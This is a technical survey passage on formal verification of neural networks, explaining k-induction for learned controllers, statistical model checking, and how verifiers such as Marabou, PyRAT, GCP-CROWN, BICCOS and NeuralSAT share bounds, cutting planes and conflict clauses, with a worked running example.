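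K-induction is easy to state, but programmers can still implement it incorrectly. Manino and colleagues report that a faulty implementation in ESBMC caused a surge of false "holds" verdicts in its 2022 and 2023 versions. Nobody found the fault until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared.

### Learned controllers

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies model checking to neural networks that manage computer systems. The paper's tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k until one of them gives an answer or time runs out. It sends each query to the network verifier Marabou as a black box, so another verifier could replace it. The earlier whiRL 1.0 had only bounded model checking, which could find violations but could not prove properties of long or endless runs.

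Three of the proofs used k-induction:

| Controller | Property | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which sets the rate for sending internet traffic | under excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora | under poor conditions, the rate eventually falls | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, which chooses video resolution | after slow downloads, the resolution falls before the video finishes downloading | 1 | about 20 minutes |

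The Aurora properties require that something eventually happen, so no finite run can violate them. To check them, Amir and colleagues use a variant of k-induction that searches for k consecutive states in which the desired event does not occur. If no such sequence exists, the event must occur at least once in every k consecutive states. The Pensieve proof depends on assumptions about the environment, including that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

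Aurora's network has only 30 inputs and 48 ReLU neurons, but five copies contain 240 ReLU neurons. Amir and colleagues warn that adding copies can increase the running time exponentially. The jump from seconds to hours is consistent with that warning, although the two properties differ in more than k. whiRL 2.0 limits the search by tightening bounds and requiring the observations shared by consecutive inputs to be equal, as with x₂′ = x₁ in the example.

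The tool also uses queries about a single copy to search for invariants. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate even when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues used binary search to find a limit on that decrease in a few seconds, checking each candidate with Marabou.

A third controller, DeepRM, schedules computing jobs. Earlier work had found counterexamples to the requirement that it wait when no resources are free. By letting the resource inputs take any value, Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that, when the queue contains identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks scheduling the second job above waiting. The counterexamples therefore reflected its normal behaviour rather than rare exceptions.

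*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) continues this approach with a framework that unrolls both the network and a script containing the property. The framework uses k copies for bounded model checking and k + 1 for the induction step, and queries a network verifier at each depth.

### Bounds that the copies could share

The bound −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 holds for every state in the square [−1, 1]², so it holds for all three copies in the example. However, a black-box verifier that receives the copies as one merged network may compute the bound three times. VNN-LIB 2.0's equal-to declarations would let the verifier compute it once. Because g is linear here, ordinary assertions can connect the copies.

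Tighter bounds need more care because they may hold at only one position in the sequence. In the third copy of the k = 2 induction query, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.125, so z₁ lies between 0 and 0.25 and the neuron is always active. In the first copy, z₁ can be −1, so applying the third copy's bound to it would exclude states that the proof has to cover. Each bound therefore needs a record of the copy it applies to and the assumptions used to derive it.

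Facts could also carry over when k increases. The bounded query for k + 1 states begins with the same initial condition and the same first k copies as the query for k. Any bound that follows from these alone remains valid, but one that also relies on the negated property may not, because the longer query allows the violation to occur one state later. If the verifier returns only "holds" or "violated", the next query has to start without these bounds.

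### Statistical model checking

SOCRATES includes an engine for statistical model checking, which samples inputs at random and estimates how often the property holds. It needs no encoding of the network's inner operations, so it can handle every kind of network the platform supports. But its result is probabilistic and does not rule out a counterexample.

Pham and colleagues demonstrate this on an ACAS Xu network and a property that forbids one particular classification. The engine tests whether a random input satisfies the property with probability at least 0.955 or at most 0.945, with both error rates set to 5 per cent. It starts with a ratio of 1, then multiplies it by 0.945/0.955 for each sample that satisfies the property and by 0.055/0.045 for each that doesn't. The engine accepts the first hypothesis once the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, about 0.053.

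If every sample passes, this takes 280 samples. The engine accepted the hypothesis after 300, exactly the number needed if one sample fails. It may therefore have sampled a violation and still accepted the hypothesis, as the method allows. SOCRATES's separate search engine found a counterexample to the same property in less than a second.

The search engine found counterexamples to this property for 28 of 36 ACAS Xu networks, yet the statistical engine accepted the 0.955 hypothesis for all 36. When Pham and colleagues raised the target probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the statistical engine still accepted the hypothesis for 14 networks. A platform that combines verifiers therefore has to store statistical results with their probability, error rates and sampling distribution, rather than as "holds".

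## Passing neuron bounds between techniques

A bound on a neuron's value is the simplest fact that verifiers can exchange, and almost every technique can use one. Linear and integer programs need bounds to encode each ReLU, and SMT solvers can skip a case split if a bound fixes the neuron's phase as active or inactive.

### Why two bounds can be combined

Suppose one technique proves l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in a region, and another proves l′ ≤ z ≤ u′ for every input in the same region. Then both statements are true for each input, so

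max(l, l′) ≤ z ≤ min(u, u′).

When two techniques bound the same neuron over the same input region, the intersection of their intervals is at least as tight as either one. It is valid whenever both intervals are, no matter how the techniques work. If the intersection is empty, either the region contains no inputs or at least one of the bounds is wrong.

To see what tighter bounds achieve, suppose the running example has another layer that subtracts 2.5 from y and applies a ReLU:

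v = y − 2.5, w = ReLU(v).

The property y ≤ 2.5 holds exactly when w is always zero. The three techniques from the first section give different ranges for v:

| Technique | Range of v | Upper limit on w |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2.5, 1.5] | 0.375(v + 2.5) |
| Linear program | [−2.5, 0.5] | (v + 2.5)/6 |
| Integer program | [−2.5, −0.5] | 0 |

The linear program lowers the largest possible v from 1.5 to 0.5, which shrinks the area of the triangle to a third. But v might still be positive, so the neuron's phase is undecided and an integer program still needs a binary variable for it. The exact bound v ≤ −0.5 shows that the neuron is always inactive, so its output is zero and it needs no binary variable. Finding the exact bound takes an integer program with two binary variables, one for each earlier neuron. In a deep network this computation can be worthwhile, because all later layers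 benefit.

### Several abstract domains in one analysis

PyRAT can run several abstract domains over a network at the same time and intersect their results. Lemesle and colleagues always include intervals, whose rule for a single ReLU is exact.

Zonotopes are one of the domains that PyRAT can add. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons share these symbols, so the domain keeps linear relations that intervals lose. For a ReLU whose input lies in [−2, 2], the zonotope rule is

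a = 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5ε,

where ε is a new noise symbol. This allows a to lie anywhere in [−1, 2], although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The interval rule gives the correct range, [0, 2].

For the output of the running example, the zonotope gives y = x₁ + 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, which lies in [−1, 3]. Intervals give [0, 4]. The intersection, [0, 3], takes its lower limit from the intervals and its upper limit from the zonotope. PyRAT can exchange these bounds without translation because both domains process the same internal representation of the network.

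### Bounds for SAT and SMT solvers

Planet, a verifier Ehlers introduced in 2017, combines a SAT solver with linear programming. The SAT solver chooses phases for the neurons. After each choice, Planet propagates the neurons' bounds through the network to find other phases the choice forces. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program. Planet then checks whether the chosen phases are still possible by solving a linear program built from triangle relaxations of the neurons.

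Before the search, Planet tightens the bounds using the property as well as the network. It adds the negated property to the linear program, minimises and maximises every neuron's value, redraws the triangles with the new bounds, and repeats. In the running example, this proves the property without any case split:

1. The first triangles give y ≤ x₁ + 2. A counterexample needs y > 2.5, so x₁ must be greater than 0.5.
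2. Since x₂ lies in [−1, 1], both z₁ and z₂ must be greater than −0.5. The old lower bound was −2.
3. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper edge of each triangle becomes a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4.
4. Adding the two neurons gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, so there is no counterexample.

Ehlers also gave Planet's linear constraints to two solvers that other people had written for other purposes, the SMT solver Yices and the integer-programming solver Gurobi. On 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions, both solvers were too slow for practical use without the constraints. With them, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases, while Yices remained slower. But the constraints could take a long time to compute. For the original version of LeNet, an early image classifier, bounding a single neuron took more than 30 minutes.

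Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, obtained bounds for an SMT-based verifier with much less computation. Their method stores an expression for each neuron. The expression is the neuron's weighted sum if the bounds show that the neuron is always active, and zero if they show that it is always inactive. If the bounds show neither, the method introduces a new symbol for the neuron and records its bounds.

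Both neurons are open over the full input square of the running example, and the method does no better than intervals there. But if x₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], both neurons are always active. Intervals then give y ≤ 3, while the expressions simplify to y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. This tighter bound proves the property for that region.

In real networks too, symbolic propagation has the largest advantage over intervals when the input region is small. Li and colleagues counted the phases each method could settle for one image and a classifier with 1,800 hidden neurons. At the smallest perturbation they compared, intervals settled 469 and symbolic propagation settled 1,773. At the largest, intervals settled 177 and symbolic propagation settled 263.

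Reluplex then received the bounds for 25 robustness queries about an ACAS Xu network. Each set of bounds took less than a second to compute. Reluplex's total time fell from 32,992 seconds to 5,076, a reduction of 85 per cent. One query went from 6,513 seconds to 141, while two easy ones took a few seconds longer.

Another query changed from "violated" to "holds". Correct bounds cannot change a verdict, so one of the two answers was wrong. Li and colleagues suspect a floating-point error. Running the network on the reported counterexample would have shown whether the first answer was correct.

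Reluplex has since given way to Marabou, which computes such bounds itself and updates them throughout the search.

### Between abstract interpretation and integer programming

In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) measured how much an integer-programming solver gains from better bounds. They tested three sources of bounds on a small classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average time per image was 123 seconds with interval bounds, 35 with bounds from linear programs, and 28 with zonotope bounds. All three versions certified 85 per cent of the images. The zonotope bounds were less precise than those from linear programs, but faster to compute.

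The verifier RefineZono also passes bounds from solvers back to abstract interpretation. It moves a zonotope through the network layer by layer. After computing a layer's weighted sums, it can use a solver to tighten their bounds before applying the ReLUs. Tighter bounds either show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, or reduce the error that the zonotope's ReLU approximation adds.

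RefineZono does not refine the first layer, where the zonotope's bounds are already exact. In the fully connected MNIST networks, it refines layers 2 to 4 with integer programs and later layers with linear programs, because integer programs take more computation as they cover more of the network.

Within a layer, the verifier skips neurons that are certain to be inactive. It ranks the others twice, by interval width and by the total size of their outgoing weights, then adds the two ranks. The solver runs for up to a second on each neuron in the top group and for less time on each in the next group. The remaining neurons keep their zonotope bounds.

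If an integer-programming solver reaches its time limit while maximising a neuron's value, it still returns a lower and an upper bound on the maximum. The upper bound is also a valid upper bound on the neuron's value, so using it is sound even though the solver stopped early. The lower bound usually comes from the best solution found so far, and using it as the neuron's upper bound could exclude values the neuron can take.

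Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that starts with the same two sums as the running example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for inputs between 0 and 1. The goal is to prove that the first output is always larger than the second. Zonotopes alone prove only that the first is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6. In the second layer, integer programs raise one neuron's lower bound from 0.5 to 1 and the other's from −1.5 to −1. Linear programs for the last layer then prove that the first output is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3.

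The gains on larger networks varied. The table shows, for four of the ten networks, the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified and the average time per image. DeepZ uses zonotopes without refinement, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs.

| Network | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
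| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 neurons | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional network | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| CIFAR10, 6 layers of 100 neurons | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks and the same number on the other four. On fully connected networks, it took roughly 1,000 times as long. The ranking of neurons may matter less than its careful design suggests. When Singh and colleagues reversed it on the nine-layer network, RefineZono certified only two fewer images.

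More recent work still uses integer programs to bound inner neurons, but makes each program smaller. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) bounds neurons layer by layer, encoding only a few important ReLUs exactly in each program and using triangle relaxations for the rest. A linear program's solution is used to help choose the important ReLUs. For the same accuracy, this method needs about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier rule based on the neurons' weights.

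The combined verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for a short time to settle the easy images, then applies small integer programs to the rest. On six networks that are hard for α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN alone left 20 to 58 per cent of the images undecided, depending on the network. The combination left 8 to 15 per cent undecided and took 46 to 420 seconds per image on average. Running α,β-CROWN for longer would probably not have closed the gap, since on one of the networks, raising its limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of verified images only from 33 to 40 per cent.

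α,β-CROWN also has a refined mode that starts from bounds computed with full integer programs. According to Liao and colleagues, this works only for networks with up to about 2,000 ReLUs.

Other current methods improve bounds without calling an integer-programming solver. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens bounds at every layer during branch and bound, because loose inner bounds lead to more case splits. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on semidefinite programming, which captures relations between neurons well but scales only to small models. The paper uses semidefinite principles to derive a formula for a linear bound, which adds just one parameter per layer to the bound-propagation verifier α-CROWN. The two techniques therefore share a formula, which α-CROWN uses to compute the numerical bounds itself.

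### Marabou 2.0: several modules, one set of bounds

Li and colleagues passed bounds to Reluplex once, before its search began. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, several techniques exchange bounds throughout the search (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*).

Marabou reads networks in ONNX and properties in VNN-LIB or its own format. Users can also add constraints through Python or C++. Marabou stores all of this in a single query object, which contains numbered variables, their bounds, linear equations and non-linear constraints. Marabou separates piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLU, which case analysis can reduce to linear ones, from functions such as the sigmoid, which has no linear pieces.

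The central component, called the Engine, has four parts:

- The Preprocessor simplifies the query and propagates bounds through all the constraints. If the bounds settle a ReLU's phase, it replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint.
- The SMT Solver performs the case analysis. For each combination of phases it reaches, it searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, by trying to reduce the total violation of the ReLU constraints to zero.
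- The Network-level Reasoner keeps the network as a graph of layers and uses it to compute tighter bounds.
- The (MI)LP Interface sends linear and integer programs to Gurobi.

The Network-level Reasoner offers seven analyses: interval propagation, symbolic propagation, DeepPoly (the default), linear programming, integer programming, a forward-backward analysis and an iterative one. Whenever the search reaches a new state, the reasoner starts from the latest bounds and immediately returns any tighter ones to the SMT Solver. Bounds also pass the other way, because each case split gives the reasoner new bounds to use.

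Marabou also expresses case splits as bounds. For a ReLU, this means adding a variable s = a − z, which is never negative. The active phase is then s ≤ 0 and the inactive phase is a ≤ 0, so phases and bounds can share one format. The solver can make or undo a split by changing a bound, without adding an equation. In the developers' measurements, this cut the running time of Marabou's own linear-programming engine by more than half.

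If the search in the running example first sets a₁ ≤ 0, a single bound settles this branch, as in the first section. In the other branch, s₁ ≤ 0 makes a₁ equal to z₁, but DeepPoly's bound on y stays at 3, so the search must also split neuron 2.

The reasoner reconstructs the network's layers from the constraints, so it doesn't need the user's network file. If the reconstruction fails, Marabou runs without the reasoner. Each reconstructed layer stores which variable belongs to which neuron, so the reasoner and the SMT Solver can exchange bounds even though they use different numbering.

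Two more modules use the Engine. The Multi-thread Manager either divides a query among several processors, by splitting the input region or the neurons' phases, or runs the same query with different random seeds. The CEGAR Solver handles sigmoid and tanh functions by approximating them with linear pieces and refining the approximation. Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi after preprocessing and bound tightening, instead of running its own search.

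*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tested how much Marabou gains from still tighter bounds. The extension first computes ordinary bounds, then selects a small group of neurons and derives inequalities that link them. It uses these inequalities to tighten the bounds on individual neurons, and can repeat the process. Each round must return bounds at least as tight as the previous ones. The extended Marabou solved 49 per cent more queries than the base version, with 17 per cent less running time. The queries covered only local robustness of fully connected MNIST networks.

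### How exchanged bounds go wrong

A bound proved for a region also holds for every part of it, but may fail outside it. Suppose one verifier finds that the exact upper bound on y is 1 for the half of the input square with x₁ ≤ 0, and another finds that it is 2 for the half with x₁ ≥ 0. The bound for the whole square is the larger number, 2. A program that intersected the two ranges would conclude y ≤ 1, which is false at (1, 0), and could then "prove" the false property y ≤ 1.5.

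Case splits restrict the region in the same way. In the Marabou search above, a₁ ≤ 0 applies only to the first branch, and the solver must remove it before exploring the second. Marabou 2.0 stores each bound and phase with its level in the search, and restores the earlier values when it backtracks. If it passed a bound to another program, it would also have to pass on the case splits that the bound depends on.

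Bounds that depend on the property are easier to misuse, because the dependence can't be seen from the input region. Planet's bound z₁ > −0.5 applies to every possible counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, but at the input (−1, 0), z₁ is −1. Shmuel and Katz allow such bounds in their definition of a derived fact, which only has to hold for inputs that satisfy both the input condition and the negated property. If the property holds, there are no such inputs, so even "z₁ = 100" counts as a derived fact. This is harmless within one query, where contradictory bounds prove that no counterexample exists. But if a verifier reuses the bounds for a different property, it may exclude real counterexamples.

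Renumbering variables, like merging layers, can attach a correct bound to the wrong neuron. Marabou's Preprocessor merges equal variables, removes constants, and renumbers the rest. Suppose the variables x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, a₁, a₂ and y are numbered 0 to 6, and the query fixes x₂ at 0. Then z₁ and z₂ both equal x₁. If the Preprocessor merges these three and removes x₂, then x₁, a₁, a₂ and y remain, numbered 0 to 3. The bound "variable 3 is at most 1" was correct for z₂, but now it refers to y, which can reach 2. Marabou keeps a table of old and new numbers so that it can report counterexamples correctly. Any program that imports or exports bounds would need the same table.

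Rounding can make a bound slightly too tight. Most linear-programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they might report a maximum of −0.0000001 for a neuron whose true maximum is 0.0000001. The next verifier would treat the neuron as always inactive. Planet compares values with a safety margin of 0.0001, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. PyRAT's pessimistic rounding prevents such errors, except on GPUs, where PyRAT cannot control the rounding direction.

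For zonotopes with additional linear constraints, PyRAT computes bounds without a linear-programming solver by multiplying each constraint by a non-negative number and combining the results. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound in exact arithmetic, so stopping the search for good multipliers early only loosens the bound. A tool that received the multipliers along with the bound could repeat the calculation with its own rounding. In the running example, the tool would add the upper edges of the two triangles, each multiplied by 1, to get y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

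## Passing case splits, conflicts and cutting planes

Besides bounds on individual neurons, verifiers derive facts about combinations of neurons, such as "no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 both active". Most of these facts come from branch and bound, the case-splitting search from the first section.

### Branch and bound on the running example

The verifier starts with the triangle relaxation over the whole input square, which gives y ≤ 3. That is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier splits on the phase of neuron 1:

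- If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0 and y = a₂ ≤ 2, which closes this case.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = z₁, but neuron 2 still has its triangle. The bound is y ≤ z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1).

The split has not improved the bound in the active case, so the verifier splits that case again, on neuron 2:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The proof takes two splits and five bound computations. On a large network, each additional level of splits can double the number of open cases, so a fact that closes cases early can save a lot of work.

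### Two cuts with different conditions

The inequality linking both neurons in the first section is a cutting plane, or cut, because it tightens the relaxation. It rearranges to

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1.

This cut gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2 without any split. The cut holds for every input in the square, whatever property the user checks, but it depends on the input region. On the larger square [−2, 2]², it fails at (2, 0), where the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.

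Another cut comes from the search. Once the verifier has closed the case in which both neurons are active, any counterexample must have at least one inactive neuron. In terms of the phase variables d₁ and d₂ of the integer encoding, this means

d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1.

The encoding also contains a₁ ≤ 2d₁ and a₂ ≤ 2d₂, so y ≤ 2(d₁ + d₂) ≤ 2, again without a split. But the cut d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 excludes some of the network's real behaviour, because both neurons are active at the input (1, 0), where d₁ + d₂ = 2. The cut is safe for the property y ≤ 2.5 only because y = 2 at that input, so the input is not a counterexample.

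A verifier that reuses d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 for another property can return a wrong answer. Suppose the next query limits x₂ to [−0.5, 0.5] and asks whether y ≤ 1.5. Any fact that held for every input in the old square still holds in this smaller region. Each pre-activation is now at most 1.5, so a₁ ≤ 1.5d₁ and a₂ ≤ 1.5d₂. Together with the old cut, these bounds give y ≤ 1.5, so the verifier returns "holds", although (1, 0) lies in the region and gives y = 2.

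The cut does remain valid for a new query if every counterexample to that query is also a counterexample to the old one. This is true of the property y ≤ 2.7 on the same square, or of y ≤ 2.5 on any part of it. A verifier that receives a cut therefore needs the region it was derived for and, for a cut like d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1, the property as well.

### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

Integer-programming solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi generate cuts automatically before they start branching. Bound propagation runs much faster on large networks because it can use a GPU, but it could not previously use general cuts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined the two in GCP-CROWN, part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which they described in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. They had noticed that leading verifiers timed out on some problems that an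 integer-programming solver settled fairly quickly, sometimes without branching.

GCP-CROWN accepts any inequality of the form

Σᵢ (hᵢ·zᵢ + gᵢ·aᵢ + qᵢ·dᵢ) ≤ c,

where the sum runs over the layers, and hᵢ, gᵢ and qᵢ list the coefficients for layer i's pre-activations, post-activations and phase variables. For the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1, these are h = (−0.5, −0.5), g = (1, 1), q = (0, 0) and c = 1. For d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1, only q = (1, 1) and c = 1 differ from zero.

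The method avoids solving a linear program by working with its dual, in which each cut has a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the running example, the term in brackets below is never negative, so adding it to y can only raise the value:

y ≤ y + β(1 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ − a₁ − a₂).

For β between 0 and 1, applying the triangles to the right-hand side gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 − β ≤ 3 − β. With β = 0 the cut has no effect and the bound is 3. With β = 0.5 the bound is 2.5, just enough to prove the property, and with β = 1 it is 2. As with PyRAT's multipliers in the previous section, the verifier can stop improving β at any time and still have a valid bound.

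Bound propagation already carries coefficients backwards from the output to the inputs. To include a cut, it subtracts β times the cut's coefficient at each neuron. The coefficient of a₁, for example, falls from 1 to 1 − β, which reduces the influence of the triangle's loose upper edge. The GPU then improves all the multipliers together using gradient steps, of which the experiments used 20.

CPLEX searches for cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound, collecting any new cuts in each round without waiting for CPLEX. If no cuts arrive, the method works like its predecessor, β-CROWN, which handles case splits but not general cuts. Zhang and colleagues switch off branching in CPLEX so that its cuts are valid in every branch of the GPU's search. They note that Gurobi is usually faster on such problems but cannot export its cuts.

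On oval20, a benchmark of three CIFAR10 networks with 100 properties each, GCP-CROWN solved every problem, in about 3 to 4 seconds on average. β-CROWN left 3, 2 and 0 per cent of the problems on the three networks unsolved after an hour. GCP-CROWN reduced the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600 for one network, but increased it from 41 to 111 for another that was already easy.

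The next table shows how many properties each method proved on two harder benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN row gives its 2021 competition results, from before it had general cuts.

| Method | oval21 (30 properties, at most 27 provable) | cifar10-resnet (72 properties) |
|---|---|---|
| MN-BaB | 10 | not supported |
| α,β-CROWN, 2021 | 11 | 58 |
| Gurobi with bounds from α-CROWN | 15 | 46 |
| GCP-CROWN | 23 | 63 |

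On oval21, the integer-programming solver beat the specialised verifier, and the combination beat both. (The paper's text gives 22 for GCP-CROWN instead of the table's 23.)

MN-BaB combines branch and bound with a multi-neuron relaxation from an earlier verifier, PRIMA. The relaxation adds inequalities that link a few neurons, such as a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1. Such inequalities usually link neurons in one layer or two adjacent ones and contain no phase variables. Zhang and colleagues examined 65,647 cuts that CPLEX produced for 39 hard oval21 properties. Every cut contained at least one phase variable, and 65,301 involved several layers. This suggests that a format limited to neighbouring neurons would lose most of the cuts an integer-programming solver can produce.

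A comparison on seven further networks is harder to interpret. PRIMA certified 37.5 to 53.5 per cent of the images, depending on the network, and GCP-CROWN certified 47.5 to 72 per cent. But β-CROWN, which uses no cuts, also certified more images than PRIMA on all seven, so case splitting accounts for part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues define a valid cut as one that removes no integer solution of the network's encoding. The property appears in that encoding only as the objective to minimise, so a valid cut holds for any property over the same region. In a ten-class robustness problem, cuts that the solver finds for one competing class could therefore help with the other eight, but the implementation starts a separate solver for each class. Sharing the cuts would also require disabling any solver feature that uses the objective to discard solutions, because such a feature would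 make the cuts specific to one property.

### Cuts from closed branches

On image classifiers with millions of parameters, CPLEX failed to solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it never started generating cuts. BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), avoids the solver by deriving cuts from branches that the search has already closed.

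Suppose a branch closes in which the neurons in a set A are active and those in a set I are inactive. No counterexample can have exactly these phases, so every counterexample satisfies

(sum of d over A) − (sum of d over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. Closing "both active" gives d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1. Closing "neuron 1 inactive" gives −d₁ ≤ −1, which means d₁ = 1.

These cuts are useless in ordinary branch and bound, because once the verifier has closed the case in which neuron 1 is inactive, d₁ already equals 1 in every remaining subproblem. BICCOS addresses this by shortening the cuts and by using them in other search trees.

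BICCOS shortens a cut by removing some of the case splits and checking whether the branch still closes. In the running example, the branch "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive" gives the cut d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0. If neuron 2 is inactive, y = a₁ ≤ 2 whether or not neuron 1 is active. The verifier can therefore drop neuron 1's split and record d₂ = 1, a stronger constraint that also applies where neuron 1 is inactive or has not been split.

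BICCOS keeps the splits whose multipliers in the bound computation are positive. It ranks the others by how much each one improved the bound and discards the lowest-ranked. It then recomputes the bound and keeps the shorter cut only if the branch still closes, so a poor ranking can waste time but cannot produce a false cut.

BICCOS begins by growing several small search trees that split on different neurons, so that cuts from one tree can be used in the others. Suppose one tree for the running example starts with neuron 1 and another with neuron 2. When the first tree closes "neuron 1 inactive", the second receives d₁ = 1. The second tree then has to split only on neuron 2, because y ≤ 2 follows in both cases. After a short time, BICCOS keeps one tree and continues with the cuts from all of them. It also examines branches with few splits first, since they give the shortest cuts. In β-CROWN,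 the order doesn't affect the total work because branches share nothing.

The table shows how many instances each method verified. The last column gives an upper limit on how many any method could verify.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN, no cuts | GCP-CROWN, CPLEX cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100-tinyimagenet-2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
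| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the two 2024 benchmarks, CPLEX produced no cuts, and BICCOS verified five or six more instances than β-CROWN. On the small networks of oval22, BICCOS also uses CPLEX cuts. Without them it verified 22 instances, fewer than GCP-CROWN. CPLEX's cuts therefore complement BICCOS's own where CPLEX can produce them.

Zhou and colleagues also gave BICCOS cuts to an integer-programming solver and compared it with Venus2, a verifier that gives such a solver its own cuts. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also splits the problem into cases. Here a search based on bound propagation supplied cuts to an integer-programming solver, the reverse of the exchange in GCP-CROWN.

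### Conflict clauses

SAT solvers have long recorded failed combinations of choices in conflict clauses, which are formulas that prevent the solver from trying the same combination again. For the closed case "both active", the clause is

not v₁ or not v₂,

where vᵢ is true if neuron i is active. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, brought this technique to network verification with NeuralSAT. Two earlier SMT-based verifiers, Planet and Reluplex, had handled the neurons' phases inside the arithmetic solver, which gave up much of the benefit of clause learning.

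NeuralSAT gives each neuron a true-or-false variable. It chooses a phase, computes bounds with linear programming and abstraction, and learns a clause if the bounds rule out a counterexample. On the running example, the search could go as follows:

1. NeuralSAT tries "neuron 1 inactive". The bound y ≤ 2 contradicts y > 2.5, so it learns the clause v₁.
2. This clause forces neuron 1 to be active. The bound is 3, so NeuralSAT tries "neuron 2 inactive". The bound falls to 2, and it learns v₂.
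3. Both neurons must now be active, which gives y ≤ 2 again. No choice is left to undo, so the property holds.

NeuralSAT can also restart, discarding all its current choices but keeping the clauses. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems it verified on one hard benchmark by 53 per cent. The benefit of restarting fits the experience with BICCOS, since a restart also creates a new tree, parts of which the old clauses can exclude.

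The clause "not v₁ or not v₂" and the cut d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 contain the same information, but verifiers use them differently. A SAT solver can infer nothing from the clause until it has fixed one of the two phases, and then it fixes the other without arithmetic. A bound propagator can use the cut before any split, which is enough to prove the property in the running example. Zhou and colleagues point out that learned conflicts translate naturally into cuts, but leave the translation for future work. Cuts from closed branches can also be translated back into clauses, but a cut such as a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 cannot, because it excludes no combination of phases.

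Like cuts, clauses are more useful when they are short. *PICID* (2025) describes an extension of Marabou that shortens them by analysing proofs. When Marabou finds that a case contains no counterexample, it can produce a proof, and PICID extracts the phase choices that the proof depends on. For "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive", a proof can use just a₂ = 0 and a₁ ≤ 2, which leaves the clause v₂. BICCOS finds the same fact by dropping a split and recomputing the bound. PICID's advantage is that each clause comes with a proof, so a recipient does not have to trust the sender.

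Clauses can also pass from one query to the next. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), a verifier starts with the clauses it learned from earlier, related queries. At each step of branch and bound, a SAT solver checks the current phases against these clauses, and either closes the branch or infers the phases of further neurons. The paper proves that this reuse is sound when the new query refines the old one. The false proof of y ≤ 1.5 above shows why this restriction matters. Because y ≤ 1.5 is a stronger property than y ≤ 2.5, its query has additional counterexamples, which the old clauses may exclude.

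### Splitting the input region along a neuron

Some verifiers split the input region instead of the neurons' phases. The resulting cases are easy to share because they involve only the inputs. In the running example, splitting the square at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5 proves the property, since the triangle relaxation gives upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three parts.

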